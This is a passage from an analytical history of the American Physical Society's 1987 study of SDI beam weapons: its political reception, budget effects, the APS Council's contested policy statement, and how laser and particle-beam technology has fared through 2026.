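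The Wall Street Journal also attacked the report in an editorial. Val Fitch, the society's president, replied in a letter that the group had "performed a monumental service to the country". In August the newspaper's editors called SDI the government's most successful engineering programme since the first Moon landing, and said the Defense Department was "where the real experts reside". A third of the physicists' panel, however, worked for the armed forces, the weapons laboratories or a defence laboratory. Gwynne, in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, had already concluded from the report's reception that people would almost inevitably interpret anything connected with such a study politically.

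### Did the society refuse to print its critics?

Seitz told the Republican members that he had spoken to the editor of Reviews of Modern Physics about printing a critical paper at the same time as the report, and had come away with "the impression" that timely publication was unlikely. By September the complaint was much more definite. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb and a leading supporter of SDI, told The Scientist that technical people working on the programme had submitted their arguments to the society for publication with the report. "They were refused," he said, calling this a failure of free speech in science. Bloembergen said the accusation unjustifiably damaged the society's reputation.

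Seitz described an editor discouraging a proposal, while Teller described the rejection of a paper, though he named no author or manuscript in the passage that Bloembergen quoted. Seitz's account is more believable, partly because he claims less. It is also compatible with Bloembergen's answer that the critics were free to submit manuscripts, since the society could have accepted these in the ordinary way while declining to delay the report for a rebuttal.

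The critics had other places to publish. Seitz published part of his testimony in The Scientist as *APS Report Has Numerous Errors*. Robert Park, the society's director of public affairs, criticised the testimony in the same newspaper on 7 September. Seitz replied in *The APS Report* that SDI's merits would inevitably emerge if the programme received enough money and support. Even the newsletter of the society's own forum, Physics and Society (1987), carried articles in July on SDI's progress by Gerold Yonas, formerly the programme's chief scientist, and Louis Marquet of SDIO.

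### The hearing of September 1987

In June some people in Washington expected the objections to lead to congressional hearings on beam weapons. The Congressional Record index entry *Committee on Armed Services (House)*, on govinfo, lists an SDI hearing on 15 September 1987 but does not name witnesses or mention the study. The committee had also taken testimony on SDI in March and July, so the September hearing may have been routine oversight.

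### Did Congress cut the budget because of the study?

The American fiscal year starts on 1 October, so Congress had set the budget for fiscal 1987 months before the report came out. Scribner writes in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* that Congress cut that year's request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. The Congressional Budget Office counted $3.2 billion for the Pentagon and about $0.4 billion for the Department of Energy. The cut was between 27% and 33%, depending on whether the request included the Energy Department's share.

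The administration had planned rapid growth for later years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* reports Pentagon requests of $5.231 billion for fiscal 1988 and $6.292 billion for fiscal 1989, and the Congressional Budget Office lists a plan for $7.4 billion in 1990.

Congress gave the Pentagon about $17.6 billion for ballistic missile defense from 1988 to 1992. This estimate is based on *Ballistic Missile Defense*, a July 1993 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. The report gives total spending of $30.4 billion through fiscal 1993. The estimate subtracts $1.7 billion spent by the Department of Energy, and the $7.3 billion the Pentagon received in 1985 to 1987 and $3.8 billion it received in 1993.

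| Fiscal year | Pentagon request or plan | Congress provided to the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | $4.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 1988 | $5.2 billion | About $3.5 billion a year, averaged over 1988 to 1992 |
| 1989 | $6.3 billion | As above |
| 1990 | $7.4 billion (planned in early 1987) | As above |

The programme's growth therefore almost stopped after 1987, and over those five years it received less than half of the $37.1 billion that the administration had planned. The physicists' report probably did not cause the slowdown, because Congress was already cutting the administration's requests by a similar proportion before the report appeared. GAO found that Congress appropriated 29% less than requested on average from 1985 to 1993, with cuts of between 20% and 36% every year.

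The administration must also have lowered its requests. Even if Congress had made the largest cut in GAO's range every year, average funding of $3.5 billion would imply average requests of about $5.5 billion, well below the planned $7.4 billion. Officials may have asked for less because of the study, but after several years of cuts they had good reason to do so anyway.

Congress also resisted SDI because of its budget and its implications for arms control. SDI had grown from 4% of the Pentagon's research budget in 1984 to 9% in 1987, and under the administration's plan it would have taken 23% by 1992, at the expense of other military research. The administration had also reinterpreted the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, to allow more testing. Many members of Congress objected, and in the summer of 1987 Senate Democrats were holding up the entire military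 budget over SDI. The dispute continued in December, when Spacewatch's *START Without SDI Limits?* (1987) described the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as leaving Congress and the White House to fight over it.

As early as January 1987, Physics Today (1987) reported that few of SDI's strongest supporters or opponents expected it to outlast Reagan's presidency in its existing form. Two years after the APS report, Fisher (1989) complained in *Congress's SDI Cuts Deserve a Bush Veto* that the armed services committees of both houses were again cutting the programme's budget drastically, this time for fiscal 1990.

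A task force of the Pentagon's own Defense Science Board, led by Robert Everett, a former president of the Mitre Corporation, reviewed SDI's first phase and also found problems. Officials classified its report as secret in June 1987, but it leaked, and Representative James Olin had it printed in the Congressional Record in July. Physics Today's *DOD Science Board finds SDI Phase I reasonable but 'sketchy'* describes the report as endorsing the APS study's main conclusion. The task force supported continued research and thought it reasonable to build a defence in phases. But it called the plan for the first phase "quite sketchy", regarded every cost estimate as unreliable, and found the vulnerability of interceptors in space "particularly disturbing". Walter Morrow of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory sat on both panels, so their agreement is not fully independent.

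In August the Boston Globe reported on a Livermore study led by Christopher Cunningham. He calculated that stopping the Soviet missiles of the 1990s would take 30,000 to 40,000 interceptors in space, whereas the administration was planning for 7,000 to 10,000. The SDI officials who had ordered the study accepted his technical assumptions but expected the Soviet Union to take longer to change its missiles. That month, aides to three senators estimated that launching a defence could cost as much as $1 trillion, a figure that SDIO called "absolutely" incorrect.

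John Pike, an SDI critic at the Federation of American Scientists, told the Globe that the APS had shown the long-term prospects to be dim and that Livermore had now done the same for the short term. He also pointed out that Livermore worked on lasers and had an interest in criticising rockets. For members of Congress voting on the first phase, the rocket studies were more directly relevant than the APS study of beams. In the summer of 1987 the House voted to cut a $5.9 billion request, which apparently included the Energy Department's share, to $3.1 billion. The Senate Armed Services Committee recommended $4.5 billion. Members had at least four critical studies available, and many had wanted to cut the programme before reading any of them.

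### The move to rockets

SDIO shifted its emphasis from beams to kinetic-energy weapons before the study was published in 1987, so the study did not cause the change. *Cold War Termination Star wars the strategic defense initiative*, an account in the historical encyclopedia American Foreign Relations, dates the shift to before the end of 1986. By then, according to this account, most of the beam programmes had moved further from a weapon design. George Pake's letter to the society's Council, excerpted in Physics Today's *Postscript* (1987), also places the shift during the study.

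SDIO had the group's draft from September 1986, so the draft could have added to its managers' existing doubts. But the managers later said the group had identified basically no new issues. Weinberger's wish to deploy something by 1994 or 1995 is a simpler explanation, because nobody could have had a beam weapon ready by then, while the Pentagon believed it could have rockets. When SDIO described the first phase to the Pentagon's review boards in the summer of 1987, it listed at least 13 major tests over five years, none of which involved a laser or a particle beam.

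The study probably had more effect on public argument. Opponents of a quick commitment to beam weapons could now quote a panel with laboratory experience and access to secret data, and supporters of early deployment had to explain why its findings did not apply to their plans. Weinberger and Holmes both answered that beams belonged to a later phase. They had a good point, but it meant giving up, at least in the near term, the technology that had made the shield seem possible to many people in 1983.

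### Spending on beams after 1987

If the study affected spending, the effect should appear in funding for the weapons it examined. A second audit, GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (June 1993), lists that funding separately. SDIO allocated about $4.9 billion to beam weapons over nine fiscal years from 1985. Annual funding peaked at $827 million in fiscal 1988, which began five months after the study's release, and fell to $162 million by 1993.

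GAO linked the programme's later loss of priority to the break-up of the Soviet Union and to President George H. W. Bush's decision in January 1991 to concentrate on limited missile attacks. These events came too late to explain the first cuts. In 1989 SDIO ended contracts to build a ground-based laser site in New Mexico and to design the system that would aim the laser's beam, citing "funding limitations" for both. SDIO had already spent about $77 million on the site and $42 million on the design.

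SDIO also gave up on the excimer laser as a ground-based weapon that year, after spending $169 million on it. GAO lists trouble during a test, low electrical efficiency and the difficulty of sending such a short wavelength through the atmosphere. The study group had written about the last two problems in 1987, but by 1989 SDIO had learned about them from its own experiments.

If the report reduced spending on beams, it most likely did so between the peak in fiscal 1988 and the change of policy in January 1991. The total budget was nearly flat during those years and the first phase was competing for the same money, which could explain the cuts even if the study had no effect. To show that the study contributed, we would need more direct evidence, such as a committee report or an SDIO memorandum from those years that cites it as a reason for cutting a beam project.

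## Did the society weaken its study by taking a position on policy?

On 24 April 1987, the day after the society released the study, the APS Council adopted a statement on SDI and sent it to the press. SDIO reprinted the one-page text. The Council listed four of the study group's findings and added three wider concerns. Finally, it judged that SDI should not be "a controlling factor" in American security planning or arms control, and that the country should not commit itself early to deploying any SDI components.

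The Council said in a note above the text that the statement was separate from the study and broader than it. Fourteen of the people who had produced the study still objected publicly.

### Which sentences came from the study?

The four findings are close to the study group's words, but the Council removed most of the qualifications. The group wrote that there was too little information at present to decide whether the necessary improvements "can or cannot be achieved", which the Council shortened to "can be achieved". The group estimated that a decade or more of research would be necessary "even in the best of circumstances". The Council kept the decade but dropped that phrase and no longer presented the figure as an estimate. It also omitted the group's remark that many of the technologies had progressed substantially in twenty years. Not all of these cuts make SDI look worse, and none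 reverses a finding, but they make it harder to see how sure the group was, which it had been careful to show.

The other five sentences go beyond the study by different amounts.

| The Council's claim, in short | Support in the study | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Even a very small share of warheads getting through would cause unprecedented suffering and death | None; the group did not study the effects of a nuclear attack | Estimates of how many warheads would arrive, and where |
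| An effective, reliable and survivable defence is probably decades away, if it ever comes | Partial: at least a decade of research before anyone could make an informed decision about beams | A forecast for the whole defence, including rockets and software |
| Building prototypes or deploying components too early risks enormous waste | Partial: the group warned against testing immature beam weapons | Cost estimates, which the group did not make |
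| SDI should not control security planning or arms control | The size of the technical gap, for beams only | Views on deterrence, treaties and the Soviet Union |
| There should be no early commitment to deployment | Strong for beams, none for rockets | An assessment of rockets |

Physicists are well qualified to make the first of these claims. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads and a defence stopped 99% of them, 100 would still arrive, and physicists can calculate what those would do to cities. But the Council could not get that calculation from a study of lasers.

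Only the last claim had practical consequences, and the study supported it least. Nobody was seriously proposing to deploy beam weapons in the early 1990s. Early deployment meant interceptor rockets, which the study group had left out. SDIO had already shifted its emphasis to rockets, as George Pake had told the same Council in his letter of 20 April. But the American Institute of Physics' press release accompanying the statement said that beams "would form the main weapons of SDI". If that had been true, a large gap in beam technology would have counted against SDI as a whole.

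Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who had been the society's president in 1986, gave a proper argument against deploying rockets early in a talk at its spring meeting on 21 April, three days before the Council acted. Drell (1987), in *Thoughts of a retiring APS president*, estimated that stopping the existing Soviet missiles would take tens of thousands of rockets in orbit, each weighing many hundreds of pounds. For example, 20,000 rockets of 500 pounds each would weigh 10 million pounds, or more than 160 space shuttle loads, without counting the satellites that carried them. The Soviet Union would need to destroy only the satellites then over its launch sites, perhaps 10% of the fleet, whereas the United States would have to protect all of them. A listener who disagreed could challenge Drell's weights or numbers, but the Council's statement contained no such estimates.

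### The authors' protest

Avizonis, Bloembergen and colleagues (1987) complained partly about the layout in *The APS Council and the DEW study*, an open letter to Val Fitch, the society's president, that Physics Today printed in October. Half a page of their findings appeared directly above the Council's opinions, and they thought readers might confuse the two despite the Council's note. They also objected to being included in statements on matters "neither we nor they studied", and urged members to read the report itself.

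Both co-chairs signed the letter, along with eleven other members of the study group and its principal consultant, Alex Glass. All five members who worked for the armed forces, a weapons laboratory or a defence laboratory signed. They had an obvious reason to worry, because their employers might have thought they shared the Council's view of SDI. But seven of the eight university professors signed too. Edwin Salpeter, Andrew Sessler and the study's executive officer, Charles Hebel, did not, and the letter contains no explanation. Hebel was one of two industrial advisers to the Council at the time, according to Physics and Society (1988), so signing would have been awkward for him.

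SDIO's directed-energy office had remarked in May that the Council had not consulted at least several members of the group. The Council might have avoided this criticism by telephoning Bloembergen or Patel before the vote.

The words "nor they" amount to a second complaint, that the Council had no study of its own to rely on. Lowell Wood of Livermore had said much the same in May. According to Physics Today, he accused the Council of judging early deployment without any technical studies by it or under its auspices. Wood exaggerated, since the Council had just published 424 pages on beams, but he was right that it had no study of rockets. The study's authors agreed with him on this point, though he was one of their harshest critics.

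Fitch replied in the same issue that he sympathised. The Council had planned a statement for more than two years, he wrote, and had discussed it at every meeting, always deciding to wait for the study. The two had come out so close together only because one of the Council's infrequent meetings fell shortly after the Pentagon cleared the report. He had seen no sign that the press confused them, and only one reference to the statement, by Flora Lewis in the New York Times of 7 July. He conceded that it might have been better not to restate the group's conclusions.

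An exchange of letters from the previous year partly confirms this history. In January 1986 a Council member, Michael Fisher, introduced a motion for an immediate public warning about SDI. According to Physics Today's *APS and SDI* (1986), the Council discussed the motion at length and then voted to set up a committee to consider whether a statement was desirable and, if so, draft one. The idea was therefore at least fifteen months old by April 1987, but the Council had evidently not yet decided to issue a statement in January 1986, so "planned" overstates how settled the matter was.

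Fitch's point about the calendar explains why the Council was able to act on 24 April, but not why it had to act then rather than wait for its November meeting, by which time readers would have had the report for more than six months.

### How Richard Wilson had handled it

Richard Wilson of Harvard, who had led the society's 1985 study of radioactive releases from reactor accidents, recommended waiting six months after the report before publishing a political statement. In a letter printed directly below that of Avizonis and colleagues, he said that physicists were entitled to opinions on the politics of beam weapons, alone or in groups. But he thought it unwise to publish a political statement before other people had time to read the report, because this lowered the report's standing.

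When Wilson presented the reactor study to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, its chairman asked him four times whether to change the requirements for emergency planning. Each time Wilson replied that his group had not considered the matter in detail and deliberately did not want to give an opinion. He added that members of the group, including himself, had opinions and would happily give them the next day. For six months he said nothing in public about nuclear power that was not in the report. He noted that the Council had "fortunately" not been interested enough in reactors to make a statement.

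This took some discipline, because the question was a natural one. If accidents release less radioactive material than experts had thought, plans for evacuating people nearby may be too strict. But the answer also depends on roads, costs and how much risk people should have to accept, which Wilson's physicists and chemists had not studied. Under his method, the chairman would still get their advice, but a day later and from named people speaking for themselves.

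Wilson believed that the reactor report was widely read because of his restraint. That is hard to verify, and the beam study was widely read too. Wilson wrote that several of his contacts in Washington were paying attention to the study and ignoring the Council.

Other readers apparently did confuse the study's findings with the Council's conclusions. The computer scientist John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, had two drafts of a letter to Fitch in his files, dated 28 November and 28 December 1987. The writers said that some of them and some of their colleagues had thought the Council regarded its conclusions as scientific consequences of the study. They had been impressed that a group including physicists who worked in defence was unanimous, so the protest by 14 of the 17 authors startled them. They asked the Council which of its conclusions depended solely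 on physics and engineering, and on which its members had acted as citizens, with their own views of the Soviet Union and how to negotiate with it. They wrote that they respected both kinds of reasoning.

The files contain no signatures and do not show whether anyone sent the letter. The question was fair, though, and Fitch's October reply had not answered it. The published highlights of the Council's November meeting mention neither the question nor the authors' protest. They record that the Council was greatly satisfied with the study and grateful to Bloembergen and Patel, who had publicly rebuked the Council a month earlier.

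### Duty and credibility

Jay Orear of Cornell, who wrote the motion of January 1986, had made the most urgent case for speaking out. He distinguished a limited missile defence, like those that Presidents Johnson and Nixon had considered, from a shield that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. He wrote that any competent physicist knew such a shield was impossible as long as the Soviet Union stayed in the arms race. The President was promising one anyway, and the public might lose more than a trillion dollars on it. Orear thought the society could not stay neutral by keeping quiet. If it set up a study without first warning the public, people would conclude that physicists thought the shield might work.

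Orear was right that people draw conclusions from an expert body's silence. But he wanted the Council to say "scientific hoax" before its own panel had reported, while that panel was relying on SDIO for secret briefings. Richard DeLauer had endorsed the study in 1983 for its impartiality, which officials would then have had good reason to doubt. Orear's claim of impossibility also depended on what the Soviet Union would do and could afford, as well as on physics. The Council did much better by waiting for the study and leaving out the word "hoax".

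The budget calendar was also an argument for speaking in April. Congress was already debating SDI's funding for the fiscal year starting in October, so a judgement the Council held back until November would have come too late for most of that debate. Drell, too, believed that scientists as a community had a special obligation to help society understand and shape the uses of their discoveries.

Frederick Seitz took the opposite view when he spoke to Republican members of Congress in May. He thought scientific societies served the nation best by avoiding political positions as far as they could, since their members could express political views in other ways. Seitz had followed his own rule to some extent by campaigning for SDI through a separate committee.

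Critics had been making a related complaint for years. In June 1985 Gregory Fossedal of the Wall Street Journal wrote that scientists had wasted their efforts on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and Soviet foreign policy, where they had no real knowledge, and had left specific scientific points unanswered. Physics Today replied by pointing to the society's ongoing study of beam weapons. It was a good reply, but the Council later made it less convincing by putting its views on arms control on the same page as the findings.

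The Hart survey suggests that the Council could at least claim to speak for most of the society's members. But a majority of physicists has no special authority on arms control, and the Council's position did not represent the members who favoured deployment.

A society does not always lose its access to officials by taking a position. In 1983 the Council passed a resolution on nuclear war, and George Keyworth, the President's science adviser, argued over it with the physicist Robert Marshak (letters in Physics Today, 1983). Two years later Keyworth still assured the study group of his cooperation. But the Council passed the resolution before commissioning the study, so nobody could mistake the resolution for the panel's findings.

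Drell met both obligations by giving the public his judgement in a way that nobody could attribute to the study group. For more than three years after his election to the society's presidential line, he kept his views on SDI out of its meetings and publications, though he gave them freely elsewhere. Once his term was over, he presented them as his own, including a budget of $2 billion to $2.5 billion a year for research that complied with the treaty.

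The statement probably harmed the study only slightly. Seitz cited it in Congress as evidence that the society was making a political declaration, but he had many other complaints. The Heritage Foundation published its first attack on the study the same day the Council met. The directed-energy office protested that the statement exceeded the study's scope, but did not blame the study group for it. Fitch admitted, however, that the timing may have made the report easier to discredit. If he was also right that the press hardly noticed the statement, the society risked some of its credibility for almost no benefit.

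### Arbiters, advocates and brokers

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke names four roles that scientists can take in disputes like this one. A pure scientist publishes results and leaves others to use them. A science arbiter answers factual questions for decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for a particular choice, and an honest broker sets out and clarifies the range of choices. Pielke regards all four as legitimate, but he objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, presenting a political preference as if science required it.

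The study group acted mostly as an arbiter and the Council as an advocate. The Council was fairly open about this and announced that it was going beyond the study. But it also wrote that SDI should not control security planning "in view of the large gap" in technology, which makes a judgement about strategy sound like a technical result. Someone who accepted every number in the study could still have wanted SDI to shape arms control, for example because the prospect of a defence might bring the Soviet Union to negotiate. Drell, who opposed early deployment, thought that SDI had helped to do this.

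Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate the roles so neatly. Heather Douglas, in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), argues that scientists need values even to assess evidence, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. The study group's dispute with Canavan over whether a particle beam must deliver 100 joules per gram or only 10 is a good example. A commander who wrongly believes a missile is disabled may lose a city, while one who insists on certainty needs a much more powerful weapon. Physics alone cannot determine which mistake is worse. The group also gave some advice when it warned against testing immature weapons.

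So the study also contained value judgements. But Canavan could find the figure of 100 joules, replace it with his own and work out what changed. Nobody could do that with the Council's judgement about arms control, because the Council had not shown how it got from the gap to the conclusion.

Neither body acted as an honest broker. To do so, it would have had to compare the main options, such as research within the treaty, early deployment of rockets or a long programme on beam weapons, and state what would have to be true for each to make sense. That work would have required economists and experts on the Soviet Union as well as physicists. The Office of Technology Assessment had attempted something like this in 1985, with supporters and opponents of SDI on its advisory panel.

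The Council could have done a small part of the job using only the study. It could have told Congress, for instance, not to count on beams for a substantial part of any missile defence the country wanted before 2000. The study group had already said as much in its first chapter, and the advice would have been useful to anyone voting on the budget, whatever they thought of SDI.

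## Has the study's judgement held up?

In 1987 the study group wrote that nobody could foresee beam weapons becoming a substantial part of a missile defence before 2000. The United States had deployed none by 2000, and in December 2026 it still has none in service against ballistic missiles. This is only weak support for the group's judgement, because funding shrank after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and without enough money the weapons would have missed the date even if the group had been wrong about the technology. A fairer test is how far each device got while SDIO was still funding it.

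The best evidence is GAO's June 1993 audit, which compared each beam programme with SDIO's 1984 plan. The auditors relied on SDIO's assessment of its own progress without verifying it, so the results probably overstate that progress.

### What became of each device

The chemical laser did best. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1989) reported that, as of April 1989, SDIO had built Alpha, a laser for use in space, but had not yet produced a beam with it. Between 1990 and 1992, Alpha produced a megawatt-class beam of the planned quality. SDIO said that the design would work in orbit and scale directly to a weapon's power. Alpha was a real advance because the record-holding laser of 1987 could not do this.

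SDIO also built a 4 m mirror out of seven segments. Engineers later joined the laser and the mirror on the ground but never launched them. If Alpha's power was 1 MW, the combination would have been 1/125 as bright as the 20 MW laser with a 10 m mirror that the two sides had argued about in 1987, and a fifth as bright as the 5 MW laser that the critics preferred. The successor programme, the Space-Based Laser, was no quicker. In *Directed-Energy Weapons*, a study for the think tank Center for a New American Security, Ellis (2015) writes that any first operational use would probably have come after 2020. The Pentagon ended the programme after technical trouble and rising costs, when it wanted interceptors that would be ready sooner.

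On 13 July 1989, a Los Alamos team tested a neutral particle beam in space by launching a small accelerator on a rocket. *A Linear Accelerator in Space*, by O'Shea, Butler and colleagues, reports that the accelerator fired hydrogen atoms for about four minutes, with an energy of 1 MeV and a current equivalent to about 5 milliamperes. The beam held together, and the team reported "no unexpected physics". The shock of separating from the booster upset a hydrogen valve, which lowered the current. The team recovered the accelerator and ran it again 13 days later.

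The test beam had at most a twentieth of the current that a weapon needed and less than a hundredth of the energy per particle. It came in five pulses a second, each lasting 50 millionths of a second, so its average power was little more than one watt. The flight settled the physics question of whether such a beam would travel cleanly through space, but it did not narrow the engineering gap.

Progress on the ground was slow too. In 1987 SDIO had called the step from 5 MeV to a weapon's energy a modest extrapolation. Six years later its main ground accelerator had reached only 3.2 MeV, although SDIO had built the parts to reach 24 MeV. SDIO had also cancelled a larger space experiment in 1988, after spending about $78 million, because it cost too much and the technology was not ready. The Pentagon's research chief, Michael Griffin, revived the idea in 2018, and officials planned a test in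 space for 2023. Defense One's *Pentagon Shelves Neutral Particle Beam Research* (2019) reports that they gave it up again within about 18 months.

The free-electron laser had one of the widest gaps in the 1987 study between the power achieved and the power needed. In 1990 SDIO hired Boeing and Los Alamos to build a multi-megawatt version in New Mexico, but that December it dropped the ground-based weapon and redirected the research towards a laser in orbit. The Army took over the project for fiscal 1994 and gave it no money. By then Boeing had run an electron beam of more than half a megawatt for over three minutes, which put the machine among the most powerful of its kind in the world. Converting all of that power into light would still have produced less than a thousandth of the gigawatt that the study group thought necessary.

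SDIO had more success with the optics for a ground-based laser. Two experiments launched in 1990 showed that a mirror in orbit could relay a beam accurately and that flexible mirrors could correct a weak beam travelling up through the air. A separate experiment corrected thermal blooming, but also at low power, so it could not settle the group's doubts about powerful beams.

Pointing improved the most. Laboratory work reduced the jitter of a pointing device to less than 100 nanoradians, or about 10 cm at a distance of 1,000 km. The group had asked for a fraction of a microradian, so the device met that requirement, at least on the ground.

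The X-ray laser is the hardest to judge. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) examined press claims that faulty instruments had given inaccurate test data, and found that the Energy Department had reconfigured its equipment. By 1993 SDIO had spent $138 million on beams driven by nuclear explosions, almost exactly what it had planned, and it listed no further money or time for them. The United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, and nobody could develop the device by experiment after that. As in 1987, nobody has publicly proved that a militarily useful version is possible, but the data are still secret.

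### Was it the technology or the money?

SDIO's managers blamed a shortage of funds. They had planned to spend about $5.7 billion on beams in six years but received less than that in nine. They also pointed out that inflation and delays had made each dollar worth less. But the shortage was uneven, which allows a rough comparison.

| Programme | Planned in 1984 | Spent by 1993 | Objectives met, according to SDIO |
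|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser in space | $1,121 million | $873 million | 3 of 4 |
| Ground-based lasers | $1,721 million | $1,244 million | 1 of 5 |
| Neutral particle beam | $747 million | $794 million | 4 of 8 |
| Tracking and pointing | $1,298 million | $1,584 million | Pointing and fast retargeting, but not long-range tracking or fire-control software |

Lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, because the particle beam and the tracking programme received more than SDIO had asked for and still fell short. The chemical laser, which the study group had placed closest to its goal, met most of its objectives with 78% of its budget. The ground-based lasers, which the group had placed furthest away, met the fewest objectives, with 72% of their budget. The objectives were not equally hard, so the share met is only a rough guide, but the group seems to have ranked the devices correctly.

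Some of the waste had nothing to do with physics. SDIO spent more than $500 million on Starlab, a tracking experiment for the space shuttle, and then cancelled it, partly because the Challenger accident had delayed the launch by nearly three years. In 1991 GAO told Congress that SDIO had often started projects with unrealistic budgets and schedules. SDIO had also cancelled or cut back major demonstrations after investing heavily in them, to keep other systems on schedule.

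In 1987, SDIO responded to the study by saying that the Pentagon could decide on full-scale development of beam weapons in the 1990s. Under SDIO's 1984 plan, officials would first decide, between 1990 and 1992, whether to build demonstration systems. By 1993 they had not reached even that point. SDIO estimated that it needed another two years for the chemical laser and four for the particle beam, at a total cost of $777 million, including the work on tracking. It then asked for only $103 million for all beam research in the following year.

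With full funding, SDIO might have been ready to decide on the chemical laser by the end of the decade, so its claim about that device was not absurd. For the particle beam, SDIO's estimate of four years from 1993 gives 1997, ten years after the study group said that finding out would take a decade or more. Budget cuts had lengthened the work, which weakens this as evidence that the group was right. On the other hand, the group meant finding out whether the weapons could do the job and survive, and SDIO was estimating the time to a smaller decision.

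### A laser shoots down a missile

The strongest evidence that missile-killing lasers are physically possible came in 2010 from the Airborne Laser, an Air Force programme started in 1996 to put an iodine laser in a Boeing 747. *The Airborne Laser* (2008), a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, describes the laser as megawatt-class, with a range of hundreds of kilometres. Its power was about 200 times the 5 kW that the best iodine laser had produced in 1987. The study group had estimated that iodine lasers needed at least 100,000 times more power, but that was for a weapon on the ground that bounced its beam off mirrors in orbit. A laser on an aircraft above the clouds, a few hundred kilometres from the launch site, needed much less.

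On 11 February 2010, off the California coast, the aircraft destroyed a liquid-fuelled ballistic missile while its engine was burning. A second attempt that day ended early because the beam was misaligned. Wilson (2010), an official news story, described the successful shot as the first lethal intercept of its kind from the air. It quoted a spokesman who said the aim had been to learn whether directed energy could shoot down a missile in flight, and that the answer was yes.

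The Defense Secretary, Robert Gates, had already decided against deploying it. On 20 May 2009 he told a House committee that he knew of nobody in the Pentagon who thought the programme "should or would ever be operationally deployed", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He said the laser would have to be 20 to 30 times more powerful to reach a missile from a safe distance. At its existing power, the aircraft would have to circle inside Iran to hit an Iranian missile. Satellite Today's *Gates Open To Buying 44 GMD Interceptors* (2009) gives his estimate that the job would take about 20 aircraft, which unofficial estimates priced at over $1 billion each. The programme was also more than six years late, and its projected cost had risen from $724 million to $3.6 billion, according to the Arms Control Association. The Pentagon ended it in December 2011, after spending over $5 billion.

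Range rises with the square root of power if the mirror and wavelength stay the same. Ignoring losses in the air, 20 to 30 times the power would therefore have increased the range only about fivefold. The society's 2003 missile-defence study had estimated the aircraft's range at about 600 km against liquid-fuelled missiles and 300 km against tougher solid-fuelled ones.

Gates's objection resembles the one the study's co-chairs made to Canavan's small lasers in low orbits, since a weak laser has to work dangerously close to its target. The comparison is imperfect because a 747, unlike a satellite, needs permission to fly over Iran.

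The Airborne Laser also tested the group's advice not to move a beam weapon out of research too soon. The Pentagon turned it from a research project into an acquisition programme in 2001 and built it around a chemical laser. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Washington Watch* (2010) quotes the Air Force's chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, calling the shootdown "a magnificent technical achievement" by a system that was not "operationally viable". He thought the future belonged to solid-state lasers, which run on electricity instead of chemicals. Of all the group's judgements, this one has had the closest thing to a fair test, though it is only one case and there would have been no shootdown without the aircraft.

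### Laser weapons in 2026

Schwartz was right about solid-state lasers, which are not on the study group's list of devices and their gaps. American forces now use them, mostly against drones. Earlier versions of a laser called LOCUST are in service, including on the southern border, according to its maker, AeroVironment. In September 2026 the Army ordered a new version for $464.8 million, which it hopes to have ready by early 2028 (Bernstein, 2026, *US Army targets 2028 for first high-energy laser counter-drone weapons*). The Pentagon also plans to put lasers at the Cape Canaveral launch site to shoot down drones (Altman, 2026, *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport*).

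These lasers are much weaker than anything the physicists discussed in 1987. *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* (Keller, 2026) lists three Army lasers, of 20, 50 and 300 kW, that the military fired in New Mexico in June. The U.S. Air Force says that a 30 kW laser can damage or destroy targets ranging from drones to small boats at several kilometres. According to industry and Navy estimates collected by Ellis, a laser needs around 100 kW against rockets and artillery shells, 300 kW against slower cruise missiles and a megawatt or more against ballistic missiles.

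The formula for brightness shows how much of the 1987 gap remains. If the Army's 300 kW laser has a wavelength of 1 micrometre and a mirror half a metre across, the 20 MW laser with the 10 m mirror would be more than 3,600 times as bright. The 20 MW laser could deliver 5 kilowatts per square centimetre at 2,000 km, whereas the Army's laser could do so only out to about 33 km, even in a vacuum. Engineers have made lasers that soldiers can carry on a truck and run from a generator, which nobody could do in 1987. They did this largely by choosing softer and closer targets.

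In 2025 the Pentagon started the Joint Laser Weapon System programme as part of the directed-energy work for Golden Dome, the US missile defence that President Trump ordered in January of that year. A laser demonstration is due in the summer of 2028. *The US military wants to showcase battle-ready laser weapons by 2028* (Keller, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May 2026 that the science of laser weapons "is largely done". That is a reasonable description of anti-drone lasers, for which the remaining problem is mass production.

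*Golden Dome* (Lamb, 2026), a technical assessment by the physicist who chaired the society's 2025 missile-defence study, considers only interceptor rockets for shooting down missiles from space and does not discuss lasers. The most optimistic forecast comes from the chairman of Rafael, the Israeli firm that makes the Iron Beam laser. He says the firm should be able to scale it up to stop ballistic missiles in the coming years, according to Aviation Week's *Rafael Sees Lasers Downing Ballistic Missiles, Eyes Golden Dome*. He may be right about short-range missiles in their final descent, which come to the defender. His forecast doesn't apply to intercontinental missiles in the boost phase, because a defence has to reach them over the attacker's territory.

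### What nobody has tested

The study group's doubts about whether beam weapons could survive in orbit and overcome Soviet countermeasures were the most awkward for SDI, and they remain untested. No country is known to have put an anti-missile beam weapon into orbit, so no opponent has had to attack one. Nobody has tried to use a particle beam to tell warheads from decoys among 100,000 objects either.

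The countries that own missiles have also had little reason to adapt them to lasers, for instance by building boosters that burn out in under a minute. Lamb gives burn times of about 170 seconds for North Korea's Hwasong-18 and 160 for Russia's Yars, only slightly shorter than that of the MX-like missile that Carter described in 1984. Probably nobody has needed a fast-burning booster, though such boosters may also be harder to build than the physicists supposed.

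## What happened when the society reviewed missile defence again?

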